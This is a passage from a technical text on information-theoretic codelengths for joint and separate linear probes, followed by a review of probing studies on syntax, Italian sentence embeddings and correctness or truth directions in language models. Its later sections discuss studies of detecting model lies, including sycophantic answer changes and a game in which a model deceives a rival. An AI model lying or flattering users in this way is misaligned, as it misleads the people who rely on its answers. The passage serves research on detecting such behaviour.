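The difference is (n − 1)b · ½ log₂ m, which for two tasks is (b/2) log₂ m.

The same reasoning applies to linear probes. As an earlier section showed, a joint probe of width r for k yes/no properties has r(d + k − r) free weights, while separate probes have kd, so the joint probe has (k − r)(d − r) fewer. For two properties, a width of 1 and a representation reduced to 50 dimensions, that is 49 fewer weights. If both properties use one direction, each tenfold increase in the number of sentences should increase the joint code's advantage by about 81 bits. At width 2, the joint and separate probes have the same number of free weights.

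The worked example simplifies by keeping the saving at exactly 18 bits. Under Baxter's assumptions, the saving would keep growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of sentences, so it would still shrink as a percentage. The formula also requires many more examples than parameters. For a representation with 4,096 entries and 1,000 sentences, it gives a saving of over 20,000 bits, even though a uniform code sends all the labels in 2,000 bits.

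Baxter also proved that joint learning has no advantage if the learner already knows the common part. A small saving from joint probes may therefore mean only that the shared directions were easy to find. If tense takes only a few bits to learn, a joint code can save very little, however much the two properties overlap.

### Paying for the shared layer once

With the variational code, the cost of the shared layer appears as a separate term. Let KL(·) stand for the divergence of a set of weights from its prior. To make the comparison fair, each separate probe should have the same two-layer form as the joint probe, with its own layer Bᵢ and head Aᵢ, and the same priors. The two totals are then:

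L_separate = KL(B₁) + KL(A₁) + D₁ + KL(B₂) + KL(A₂) + D₂

L_joint = KL(B) + KL(A₁′) + KL(A₂′) + D₁′ + D₂′

The primes mark the joint probe's heads and data code lengths. If these equal those of the separate probes, and all three layers have the same code length, the joint code is shorter than the separate codes combined by exactly KL(B).

However, the layers often don't take the same number of bits. Suppose each property needs 20 layer weights, at 3.3 bits per weight. The two separate layers then take 66 bits each, or 132 in total. If a single column of B works for both properties, the joint layer also takes 66 bits, which saves 66 bits. If the properties need different columns, the joint layer takes 132 bits and saves nothing. A joint probe always has one shared layer, but its code is shorter only if both properties use the same parts of that layer.

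Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, used almost the same quantities to define a distance between tasks. The distance from task 1 to task 2 is the divergence of a model for both tasks minus the divergence of a model for task 1 alone, which is the extra information needed to add task 2. Unlike the joint saving, this distance depends on the direction. Suppose a probe takes 100 bits for a full set of part-of-speech tags, 10 bits for a noun-or-not property, and 102 bits for both together. The distance is 2 bits from the full tags to the noun property and 92 bits in the other direction. The saving is 8 bits either way, which is 80% of the bits for the noun property but only 8% of the bits for the full tags. Comparing the saving with the number of bits each property takes alone can therefore show that one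 property is largely contained in another.

The online and variational codes can give different joint savings. In an extreme case, the number labels are an exact copy of the tense labels. The variational code shows a saving because it counts the bits for the layer only once. The online code shows no saving. The sender encodes both labels of a sentence with the same probe, and the copies add nothing to the training data, so each block takes exactly twice as many bits as it would for tense alone. Baxter's formula doesn't apply here because it assumes that each task has its own independent examples.

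Sending all the tense labels first, and then the number labels with a layer already trained on tense, would recover the saving in the online code. But by then the layer may have memorised the tense labels of the same sentences. If tense and number labels are correlated, the number head can use the memorised labels, so the dependence between labels again affects the code length even though the heads are independent.

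### Savings without common directions

Two properties can be encoded more efficiently together than separately, even if their directions are at right angles. *The Information-Theoretic Benefit of Shared Representations under Orthogonality Constraints* (2026) proves this for a family of functions. Each target has the form fᵢ(g(x)), where g is unknown but the same for every target, and the known functions fᵢ make the targets orthogonal to one another. Joint coding reaches a lower error than separate coding with no more bits because it needs to describe g only once, even though the targets are uncorrelated.

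Linear probes can show a similar effect. Suppose the tense and number probes use the same 20 of the representation's 4,096 entries, but their weight vectors are at right angles. Listing these entries takes about 179 bits. With a prior that favours switching off whole entries, similar to the one Voita and Titov used for neurons, a joint probe encodes the list once and separate probes encode it twice, so the joint code saves about 179 bits even though the directions are at right angles. Whether this counts as sharing depends on the question. The two properties are in the same part of the vector, but each could change without affecting the other. A joint saving is therefore direct evidence of shared learning but only indirect evidence of shared directions.

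The saving can also be negative. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025), which trained small networks on arithmetic tasks, found that pairing two hard tasks often increased the network size needed when the tasks shared no low-level building blocks. In a joint probe, a layer that is too narrow lengthens the code for the data, and a wide one gives each head more weights to learn. Researchers should report a negative saving as it is. Replacing it with zero, on the grounds that the sender could always use separate probes instead, would make the average over several runs too high.

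### Why pooled compression ratios mislead

Compression, the uniform codelength divided by the actual one, is convenient for a single property but unreliable for comparing joint with separate probes. Suppose one code reduces a yes/no property of 1,000 sentences from 1,000 bits to 250, a compression of 4, and a separate code reduces a 16-class property from 4,000 bits to 500, a compression of 8. The average compression is 6, but dividing the total uniform codelength by the total actual codelength gives 5,000 / 750 = 6.7. The higher pooled figure could be mistaken for a benefit of sharing, although it comes from the same two separate codes.

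The pooled ratio is an average of the individual ratios weighted by codelength. It exceeds the plain average here because the property with the higher compression also has the longer code. The error can also hide a saving. If the 16-class property goes from 4,000 bits to 1,000 and the yes/no property from 1,000 to 125, the compressions are again 4 and 8, but the pooled figure is 4.4. A joint probe that saved 200 of the 1,125 bits would raise it to 5.4, still below the plain average of 6.

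Comparing bits avoids both errors. If a ratio is needed, the baseline for a joint probe is the total uniform codelength divided by the total separate codelength. This baseline is 6.7 in the first example and 4.4 in the second.

### Weighted training, unweighted bits

The losses used to train a joint probe may be weighted, since the weights are part of the training procedure that the sender and receiver of an online code agree on. But sending a label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, whatever weight the label's property had in training.

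Adding up weighted losses can therefore make a joint code look shorter than the separate codes when it is longer. Suppose the weights are 1.6 for tense and 0.4 for number, and the joint probe encodes tense in 235 bits and number in 260. The joint codelength is 495 bits, 7 more than the separate total of 488. But the weighted sum is 1.6 × 235 + 0.4 × 260 = 480, which is 8 less than the separate total.

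Achille and colleagues multiply the divergence term in the variational code by a factor β, which controls how strongly training favours simple models. A researcher may train with any β, but the result is a codelength only if β = 1, so that the divergence counts in full.

The code length must also include the bits needed to specify any settings that the sender chose by looking at the labels. Specifying one of 90 combinations (nine loss weightings at ten widths) takes log₂ 90 ≈ 6.5 bits, more than a third of the saving in the worked example. The joint code needs most of these extra bits, because the separate probes have no loss weights to choose. Fixing the settings in advance using other data avoids the extra bits.

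### Sixty models in one code

Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, measured how many bits joint encoding saves, though for the weights of whole networks. They used United States census data to train one network for each of 60 regions to predict whether a person's income is above a threshold. Each network has 11,810 weights, but these are a combination of five basis vectors learned from all the regions. Once these vectors are known, five numbers specify the network for one region, and 300 specify all 60 networks.

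Zakerinia and colleagues rounded each of these numbers to one of ten values and encoded all 300 together. The list of values took 160 bits, the frequency of each value took 90, and the numbers themselves took 874, for a total of 1,124 bits. Encoding the same numbers separately for each region took 2,591 bits, more than twice as many.

Most of this difference probably comes from not repeating a code's fixed overhead for every region, rather than from resemblance between the models. With one common list of ten values, a code that treated all the values as equally likely would need only 160 + 300 × log₂ 10 ≈ 1,157 bits. Using the measured frequencies saves only 33 more bits.

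These totals also leave out the five basis vectors. A fuller account in the paper's appendix includes them, uses a slightly different encoding of the 300 numbers, and compares the result with networks trained entirely separately. The table gives the figures for four of the datasets.

| Prediction | How the tasks differ | Separate (bits per task) | Joint, with the basis (bits per task) |
|---|---|---|---|
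| Income | Region | 213 | 38 |
| Sentiment of reviews | Product reviewed | 216 | 39 |
| Handwritten digits | 200 pixels rearranged | 855 | 94 |
| Handwritten digits | Names of the classes permuted | 854 | 651 |

For the income data, the joint code is 82% shorter and the networks fit slightly better, with a training error of 27.2% compared with 28.0%. This result is much stronger evidence of shared structure than the comparison of 1,124 with 2,591 bits.

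The digit tasks with permuted class names show how much the result depends on the form of the code. A network that solves one of these tasks also solves any other once its outputs are reordered, so the tasks have almost everything in common. Yet the joint code saves only 24%, presumably because it can express similarity only as a common basis for the weights, which doesn't fit a reordering of outputs well. A small saving may therefore mean that the code can't describe what the tasks share.

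These results don't show that a network uses one representation for several properties. The bits here encode the weights of networks trained from scratch, whereas a probe's codelength is the number of bits needed to encode labels given a frozen representation. The 60 income tasks are also all the same question about different regions, so it would be surprising if their solutions had little in common.

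*Estimating Relatedness via Data Compression* (Juba, 2006) shows theoretically that compressing independently learned solutions to several tasks can guarantee that the tasks are related enough to benefit from joint learning. The method could be adapted to probes by training them separately and then compressing their weights together. A researcher who already has dozens of separate probes would then not need to train a joint one.

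### Few probing studies make this comparison

Very few published probing studies, if any, report both a joint codelength and the corresponding separate ones. Researchers usually compute one codelength per property, as Voita and Titov did for each of their tasks and Astrach and Pinter did for each phonological feature. The figures of 488 and 470 bits above are invented, and there is no body of results showing how large a joint saving typically is.

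Astrach and Pinter's data would be a good place to start because every sound has a value for every feature. The separate total would be the sum of the codelengths they computed, before they divided the uniform codelength by each one. Balancing the labels would be difficult because English nasals, such as "m" and "n", are voiced, and the language has no voiceless ones. A joint saving for nasality and voicing could therefore reflect only which sounds a language has.

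The closest existing comparisons use accuracy. Azizian and colleagues found that a single probe trained on all their question-answering tasks did about as well as one made by adding the weights of separately trained probes. Their comparison doesn't include how many examples each kind of probe needed, so it doesn't show whether joint training saves examples.

### Controls for the joint saving

If the researcher shuffles the number labels across sentences, encoding them should take about 1,000 bits with either kind of probe, and the joint saving should be close to zero or negative. A positive saving suggests a problem in the comparison. For example, a separate probe may be overconfident in the early blocks and use 1,050 bits on the random labels, while a narrow joint probe overfits less and uses 1,010. The joint code would then save 40 bits even though the shuffled labels have nothing to share.

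Another useful control is to shuffle the tense and number labels together, so that each sentence receives both labels from some other sentence. This removes the labels' connection to the representation but keeps the correlation between them. In the correlated sample, a code that predicts number from tense would still save around 531 bits, whereas a joint probe with independent heads should save none. The control is therefore a quick check that neither label has leaked into the other's prediction.

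Pairing tense with a control task, such as a random label for each main verb, works for codelengths as it does for the width sweep. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* used a similar control for addition. Training jointly on easier arithmetic tasks had helped networks learn addition, but it no longer helped when the task was shuffled so that the numbers lost their usual structure. This suggests that the benefit had come from that structure.

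The total saving can be misleading in this control, because memorising takes many more bits through a narrow shared layer. The total saving with the control task may then be strongly negative, and almost any real partner would give a larger one. With independent heads, the joint codelength is a sum over properties, so the researcher can look at tense alone. If the codelength for tense falls from 244 bits to 230 with number as its partner and to 232 with the control task, only 2 of the 14 bits saved are specific to number.

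**Balanced data in every block.** Most of the saving comes from the early blocks, so balancing the dataset as a whole is not enough. When balanced data is randomly ordered, there is an 11% chance that the two labels agree in at most two or at least eight of the first ten sentences. The labels in the joint probe's first training set are then strongly correlated. Drawing equally from each combination of labels within every block, as far as the block size allows, prevents this.

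**Repeated data orders.** A difference of 18 bits can easily be noise. Suppose each codelength varies between data orders with a standard deviation of 10 bits. If the three codelengths in the saving vary independently, the saving has a standard deviation of about 17 bits, nearly as large as the saving. Averaging over ten orders reduces the standard error to 5.5 bits. Using the same orders and seeds for the joint and separate probes should reduce it further, since an unlucky set of early sentences then raises both the joint and separate codelengths.

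## What studies that trained probes jointly have found

Hardly any studies have published codelengths for joint probes, so the evidence comes from how well the probes predict and which parts of the representation they use. Most of this evidence suggests that models encode the properties separately, such as syntax and word meaning, or the correctness of arithmetic and the correctness of trivia. How strong each result is depends on design choices described in earlier sections, especially the amount of training data and whether the properties have the same inputs.

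### Eight objectives in one rotation of BERT

A dependency tree of "The dogs chased the ball" puts "chased" at the top, "dogs" and "ball" one step below it, and each "the" one step below its noun. The tree gives every word a depth and every pair of words a distance, the number of steps between them. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, trained probes to predict depths and distances from BERT large, which has 24 layers of 1,024 dimensions.

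They built on a probe that Hewitt and Manning had published in 2019. It learns a matrix M such that

‖M(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the tree distance between words i and j

Any such matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along each axis, and a second rotation. The second rotation doesn't change distances, so Limisiewicz and Mareček dropped it. That leaves a rotation Vᵀ and a scaling vector s with one entry per dimension, and the predicted distance becomes

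‖s ⊙ Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In the joint probe, every objective uses the same rotation but has its own scaling vector. An objective ignores any dimension where its scaling is zero, so the scaling vectors show which dimensions two objectives have in common. Separate probes don't allow this comparison, because each one rotates the space differently.

The eight objectives were depth and distance in each of four structures: dependency trees, a tree of word meanings from the WordNet dictionary (where "dog" is below "animal"), the order of words in the sentence, and random trees as a control. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and true values, each at its best layer. A correlation of 1 is perfect.

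| Objective | Scaling without rotation | Separate probe | Joint probe for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency depth | 0.459 | 0.858 | 0.852 |
| Dependency distance | 0.513 | 0.842 | 0.832 |
| Lexical depth | 0.572 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Lexical distance | 0.560 | 0.803 | 0.792 |
| Position | 0.232 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| Distance in position | 0.441 | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Random depth (training data) | 0.008 | 0.136 | 0.107 |
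| Random distance (training data) | 0.149 | 0.220 | 0.208 |

Joint training lowered the correlation by at most 0.011 on the six real objectives. The loss looks larger on a more practical measure. When Limisiewicz and Mareček built whole dependency trees from the predicted distances, joint training reduced the share of correct links from 82.5% to 79.0%.

A small loss is not evidence of sharing here, because the rotation keeps all 1,024 dimensions and so acts as a wide shared layer. But the common rotation does restrict all the objectives to the same set of perpendicular axes. Two objectives can use the same axis or axes at right angles, but not directions 60 degrees apart. The joint probe also has about an eighth as many free parameters as eight separate probes (roughly 532,000 against 4.2 million). Since it performs nearly as well as they do, the restriction seems to suit BERT fairly well.

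### How much overlap would chance produce?

At layer 16, the joint probe used 126 dimensions for dependency distance and 131 for lexical distance, with none in common. If the two sets were drawn independently at random from the 1,024 dimensions, they would share about 16 on average (126 × 131 / 1,024), and would share none about once in a hundred million draws.

This baseline is rough because many dimensions are unused. The published overlaps imply that the eight objectives together used between 470 and 546 dimensions. If the unused dimensions were never candidates, the expected overlaps roughly double. That higher baseline is probably too high, since some dimensions would go unused by chance, so a fair baseline lies between the two.

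| Distance objectives | Dimensions used | In common | Expected, from 1,024 | Expected, from 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency and lexical | 126 and 131 | 0 | 16 | 33 |
| Dependency and position | 126 and 70 | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| Dependency and random | 126 and 262 | 30 | 32 | 66 |
| Lexical and position | 131 and 70 | 7 | 9 | 18 |
| Lexical and random | 131 and 262 | 19 | 34 | 69 |
| Position and random | 70 and 262 | 50 | 18 | 37 |

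The separation of syntax from word meaning holds under either baseline. The method can also find expected overlap. For example, 48 of the 62 dimensions for dependency depth were among the 126 for dependency distance, when about 8 would be by chance.

The overlap between syntax and position is less secure. Limisiewicz and Mareček attribute it to word order, which often indicates which words depend on each other. This is plausible, but position overlaps with the random trees by about the same factor, nearly three times the lower baseline, even though random trees have no real connection to word order. Perhaps the dimensions that encode position help with any task that requires telling the words of a sentence apart.

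Three features of the design limit what the zero means. First, the lexical objectives covered only pairs of nouns and pairs of verbs, whereas the dependency objectives covered all words, so their inputs differed even though the sentences were the same. Second, the count shows only which dimensions the probe selected. In a separate probe for lexical distance, deleting a random half of the selected dimensions lowered the correlation only from 0.805 to 0.722, so the information is spread out and other selections might work almost as well. Third, the result depends on the layer. Syntax and word meaning were also disjoint at layer 6, but the separation was weaker in the first layer and almost vanished in the top one.

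### Three kinds of Italian puzzle in one compression

A narrower shared layer makes the test stricter. In *Exploring Italian sentence embeddings properties through multi-tasking*, Nastase, Samo and colleagues (2024) used such a layer to study what single-vector summaries of Italian sentences encode. Their tasks were puzzles in which the solver picks the sentence that completes a series governed by hidden grammatical rules. One type of puzzle concerned subject-verb agreement, and the other two concerned the roles that a verb assigns to its subject and object.

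The lower level of the puzzle-solving network compresses each sentence vector, and the upper level uses the compressed vectors to choose an answer. The single-task version has a separate compression for each type of puzzle. In the joint version, all three types use the same compression, followed by a separate component for each type, like a shared layer with three heads.

Nastase and colleagues found that the F1 score for agreement (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.909 when the task had its own compression and 0.772 when it shared one with the other tasks. They had expected the tasks to help each other, since all of them depend on how a sentence divides into phrases and what properties the phrases have. Each wrong answer option breaks a particular rule, so the errors also show which information was lost. From the scores and errors, they concluded that the sentence vectors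 encode the clues for each task differently and do not seem to contain abstract notions such as phrases and semantic roles.

The drop has at least two other possible explanations. The joint network had 1,000 training examples for each task, while the single-task networks had about 2,000 to 3,000. Some of the loss may come from having less data, and training the single-task networks on 1,000 examples would show how much. The compressed vector may also be too small for three tasks, even if they overlap. As the width sweep showed, when two properties with a cosine of 0.6 have to fit in one direction, each loses a fifth of its signal. Without results at several widths, a drop from 0.909 to 0.772 could reflect anything from no overlap to a good deal of it. Inferring that the vectors contain no phrases because no common compression emerged is an even larger step, since training can fail to find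 a common code that exists.

### One probe for correct answers to seven kinds of question

Azizian and colleagues studied one property, whether a language model's answer is correct, across seven tasks. If the model has one internal signal for correctness, a probe trained on trivia should also distinguish correct from incorrect answers in arithmetic.

They used general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), questions about a given passage (SQuAD), biology questions (BioASQ) and arithmetic problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). In the main experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions and another language model judged its answers. The input to the linear probes was the 3,584 numbers in the last layer at the end of each answer. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

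Azizian and colleagues compared several kinds of training:

- **The target task only.** These probes did best on every task. On other tasks they mostly did much worse, although the general-knowledge tasks transferred well to one another.
- **All tasks except the target.** Performance still dropped substantially on the target.
- **The span of the other probes.** Here the probe trained on the target task's own labels, but its weights had to be a combination of the six other tasks' probes. This also fell short of an unrestricted probe.
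- **All seven tasks.** One probe trained on everything came close to the task-specific probes.
- **No joint training.** Adding up the weights of the seven separate probes gave roughly the same performance as training on all seven tasks.

A more complex probe, a mixture of 16 small nonlinear networks with a gate to select among them, did no better on a new task than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks. Probes restricted to a few dimensions also used different dimensions for different tasks. Most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of these dimensions, though TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30%. Azizian and colleagues concluded that language models probably have several geometries of truth, each specific to a type of task.

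A probe trained on all seven tasks is more constrained than the joint probes in earlier sections. It has one set of weights and no separate heads, so it can't reverse its direction for a task in which correct answers score low. Even if it performed poorly, the tasks could still share a direction whose sign differs between tasks.

### What adding the probes can and cannot show

Azizian and colleagues regard the match between joint training and simple addition as striking evidence that the directions are orthogonal. They argue that adding overlapping directions would cause destructive interference. But directions cancel only if they partly oppose each other, and adding two identical directions gives the same direction again.

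The match would also be expected whatever the angle between the separate probes. If all the tasks have the same whitened inputs and equally many examples, and training minimises squared error, a probe trained on all of them learns exactly the average of the separate solutions, which is proportional to their sum. Logistic regression, which Azizian and colleagues used, should give a similar result, though not necessarily the same one.

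The summed probe's accuracy is more informative. The table gives its expected accuracy on a target task in four idealised cases, assuming that inputs are normally distributed and that each separate probe is always right on its own task. In the "half common" case, each solution is the sum of a common part and a task-specific part of equal length, so any two solutions have a cosine of 0.5. In the last case, the inputs for each task vary only along that task's own directions.

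| Training tasks | One common direction | Half common | Right angles, same inputs | Right angles, separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One other task | 100% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Six other tasks | 100% | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| All seven tasks | 100% | 77% | 62% | 100% |

Azizian and colleagues found that probes performed much worse when trained without the target task, but only slightly worse when trained on all seven tasks. Perpendicular directions alone would not produce this pattern, since seven of them in the same inputs would make the summed probe much worse. The last column fits the results best. In that case, the other tasks' weights do little harm because the target's activations hardly vary in those directions.

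This agrees with part of the authors' explanation. They plotted the activations with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together, and found that most tasks formed separate clusters, while the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary. But separate clusters alone don't explain failed transfer. Two clusters can be far apart even if the direction from wrong to correct answers is the same in both. A probe trained on one would then rank the answers in the other correctly, and the distance between the clusters would not affect its AUROC.

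Inputs from different tasks also have to vary in different directions within their clusters. If they do, the probes end up at right angles almost automatically, because weight decay removes weight from any direction in which a task's inputs don't vary. The angles then reflect the difference between a trivia question and an arithmetic problem as much as they reflect how the model represents correctness.

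The test with the other probes' span is limited for a similar reason. In the "half common" case, half of every solution's signal lies in one common direction, but the best combination of the six other solutions reaches only 73% accuracy, compared with 100% for the target probe. Lower accuracy therefore shows that the target has some part of its own, not that the common part is missing.

### A general direction or a sum of specific ones?

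*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct reply. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of true and false statement (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and on several kinds of lying. Probes trained on any one of the five worked well on the others. But they almost entirely failed (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and on statements made after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the datasets still did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

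Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general truth direction exists and that single-task training fails to find it. Azizian and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar result. Both groups found that one probe trained on everything performs nearly as well as specialised ones. Ying and colleagues are right in the literal sense that one direction works for all the tasks, but such a direction can be a sum of unrelated ones, as the last column of the table shows. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this possibility when they discuss why the general direction is hard to use for steering. The transfer among the five kinds of statement is better evidence of sharing, because those probes had no training data from the kind they were tested on.

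Ying and colleagues also dispute the use of the ordinary cosine, which correlated only moderately with transfer in the earlier study (r = 0.59). They weighted the cosine by the covariance of the test data, so that directions in which the activations barely vary have little effect. This weighted cosine, which equals the cosine after whitening, explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

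Leaving the target task out of joint training is a way to distinguish a general direction from a sum of task-specific ones. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Confidence Manifold* for eight models and four datasets of questions and claims. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on the three other datasets. Training on three datasets and testing on the fourth raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. For example, Mistral-7B went from 0.39 to 0.81 and Qwen2-7B from 0.66 to 0.91. The three GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. They are the smallest models and the only ones without instruction tuning, so either difference could be the reason.

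This is stronger evidence for a common component, but the joint probe was compared only with probes trained on TruthfulQA, which is an unusual dataset. Some of the gain may come from adding more typical questions rather than from combining tasks. Comparing the joint probe with the best single-dataset probe for each target would settle this. Cho and colleagues also left a fifth dataset, HaluEval, out of the average. The TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99.

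Differences in tasks may explain much of the disagreement between Cho and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues. Cho and colleagues used no arithmetic, and they scored right and wrong answers from the datasets instead of the model's own answers. Other work has also found different results on arithmetic. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), probes trained to predict from a TriviaQA question whether the model would answer correctly did no better than chance on GSM8K, however much training data they had. The comparison methods trained on TriviaQA also failed on GSM8K, so the problem may not be specific to activations.

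Other results from 2026 support separate directions. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of three benchmarks from the average difference between correct and wrong answers: ARC (school science), MMLU (high-school biology) and TruthfulQA. In two of their models, all the cosines between these directions were below 0.15. The ARC direction still picked correct answers on related MMLU subjects 6 to 20 percentage points more often than the model's own probabilities did, but it failed on TruthfulQA. Nearly perpendicular directions can therefore transfer, which supports the objection to ordinary cosines. Estimating each direction from only fifty questions also adds noise, and noise in thousands of dimensions pushes cosines towards zero.

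### Other reasons for failed transfer

A probe can fail on a new task even if the model represents correctness the same way in both tasks. Within one dataset, correct answers may be shorter than wrong ones or use different phrases, and a probe may learn these differences instead. To prevent this, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, appended "True" or "False" to each of the model's answers and trained a probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. They used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers with each word, so neither the answer nor the added word is informative alone. The probe has to combine the added word with something about whether the answer is correct.

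They trained only on TriviaQA and compared these probes with ordinary ones that predict correctness directly. For the model Gemma-2-2b, the results were:

| Test data | Ordinary labels (AUROC) | Balanced labels (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 |
| PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 |

The balanced probes were slightly worse on the training task and clearly better on other tasks. They scored higher in five of six transfer tests across three models, though the gain on HaluEval was under 0.02 for Llama-3.2-3B. The two kinds of probe also read different positions in the text, so the labels may not fully explain the difference in performance.

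Bhandari and colleagues conclude that language models encode a transferable correctness signal. However, all three of their datasets contain factual questions, and Azizian and colleagues had already found transfer among datasets of that kind. The experiment shows that cleaner labels can improve transfer among similar tasks, but not that trivia and arithmetic share a signal. Narrow layers may also weaken transfer to some datasets. When Bhandari and colleagues limited the Gemma probe to the 64 directions in which TriviaQA activations varied most, it kept 95% of its above-chance performance on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

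Wording alone can even push transfer accuracy below chance. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) revisits probes that Marks and Tegmark trained in 2023 on true and false statements. A classifier that saw only word sequences was trained on statements that one number is larger than another, and it got every "smaller than" statement wrong. On the same test, the published probe for Llama-2-13B was right 7% of the time, and the one for the 70B model was right 55% of the time. Surface wording would lead to almost the same failure as the 13B probe's, although that result looks like a reversed truth direction.

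When two labels coincide on all the training data, the data can't determine which one a probe learns. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model has a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Probes trained only on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when the model, Gemma-2-9B, faced a rival. Probes trained on both ally and rival cases reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still readable. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain.

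The seven question-answering tasks may contain milder versions of the same problem. If correct answers correlate with familiar names in trivia and with small numbers in arithmetic, separate probes will learn different cues, while training one probe on both tasks somewhat favors cues that they share.

Results also depend on the layer probed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on such sentences but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled both. Probes could detect truth in arithmetic only in later layers. Azizian and colleagues checked two depths, the last layer and a point three quarters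 of the way through, so a poor choice of layer is less likely to explain the gap between trivia and arithmetic. However, Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes grow less reliable as a statement takes more steps to check, so some of that gap may be due to the difficulty of the statements.

### Whether models use the general direction

A direction that predicts correctness in every task may not affect how the model answers. Ying and colleagues tested this by adding truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the log-probability of the correct answer, relative to a wrong answer of the same type, by 0.05 on average, but the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

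They suggest that the general direction a probe finds may be a mixture of specific directions, and that only the specific ones affect the output. The effects are small, though, and the test contains only factual questions, which favours directions learned from factual statements. The general direction also had to fit sycophantic lies, and the direction specific to those lies did even more harm. Repeating the experiment on a mixture of tasks could show whether the general direction has no effect on the output or was just a poor match for this test.

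## Comparing separately trained probes by their angles

Several disagreements about correctness probes depended on the cosines between directions researchers had learned separately. This comparison requires no joint probe, loss weights or choice of width. For example, a researcher can train one probe for tense and another for subject number, then measure the angle between their directions. But the angle also depends on the noise in the activations, the penalty used in training and the number of examples, so a large angle is weak evidence that a network represents two properties separately.

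### From cosines to principal angles

For two linear probes with weight columns θ₁ and θ₂, the cosine similarity is

cos(θ₁, θ₂) = θ₁ᵀθ₂ / (‖θ₁‖ ‖θ₂‖)

Its sign depends on which class the researcher codes as positive, so only the size matters for sharing.

A property with more than two classes uses several directions, which together span a subspace. Principal angles, which *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) traces to a 1973 paper by Björck and Golub, extend the comparison to subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace runs out of directions. The computation has three steps:

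1. Convert each probe's weight columns into an orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular unit columns that spans the same subspace. Call the two bases Q₁ and Q₂.
2. Compute M = Q₁ᵀQ₂ and its singular values.
3. Take the inverse cosine of each singular value to get the principal angles.

This works because every unit direction in the first subspace can be written as Q₁a, and every one in the second as Q₂b, where a and b are unit vectors. The cosine of the angle between two such directions is aᵀMb, and its largest value is the largest singular value of M.

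Suppose tense and aspect have three values each. The tense probe uses the first two coordinates of the representation. The aspect probe uses the first coordinate and the sum of 0.6 times the second and 0.8 times the third. M then has 1 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 0 and 53 degrees. The properties share one direction and partly overlap in another, which readers couldn't tell from the average angle of 27 degrees alone.

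Researchers often report the average squared cosine instead, which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Using this score, *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) found largely disjoint subspaces for different semantic domains in Llama3-8B, with some overlap between the spatial and ordinal domains.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) notes that when a probe has one weight column per class, only the differences between the columns matter. Such probes therefore need the average column subtracted from each column before the basis is computed, which leaves the C − 1 dimensions that C classes require.

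### Nine tasks during BERT's training

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) used principal angles to track how BERT's representations changed during training. They probed 290 checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) from five random seeds, covering 2 million training steps. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear probe for each of nine tasks, which ranged from parts of speech and syntactic dependencies to sentiment and question answering. They trained the probes with a variational code, which favours probes with few nonzero weights.

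The subspaces for parts of speech and dependencies were highly similar, while the subspace for topic classification was more distinct. Subspaces for related tasks overlapped most between about 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, and less later. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that tasks share information during a critical phase of learning and then specialise. They suggest that training a network on several tasks at once may therefore work best early on, but leave this to future work.

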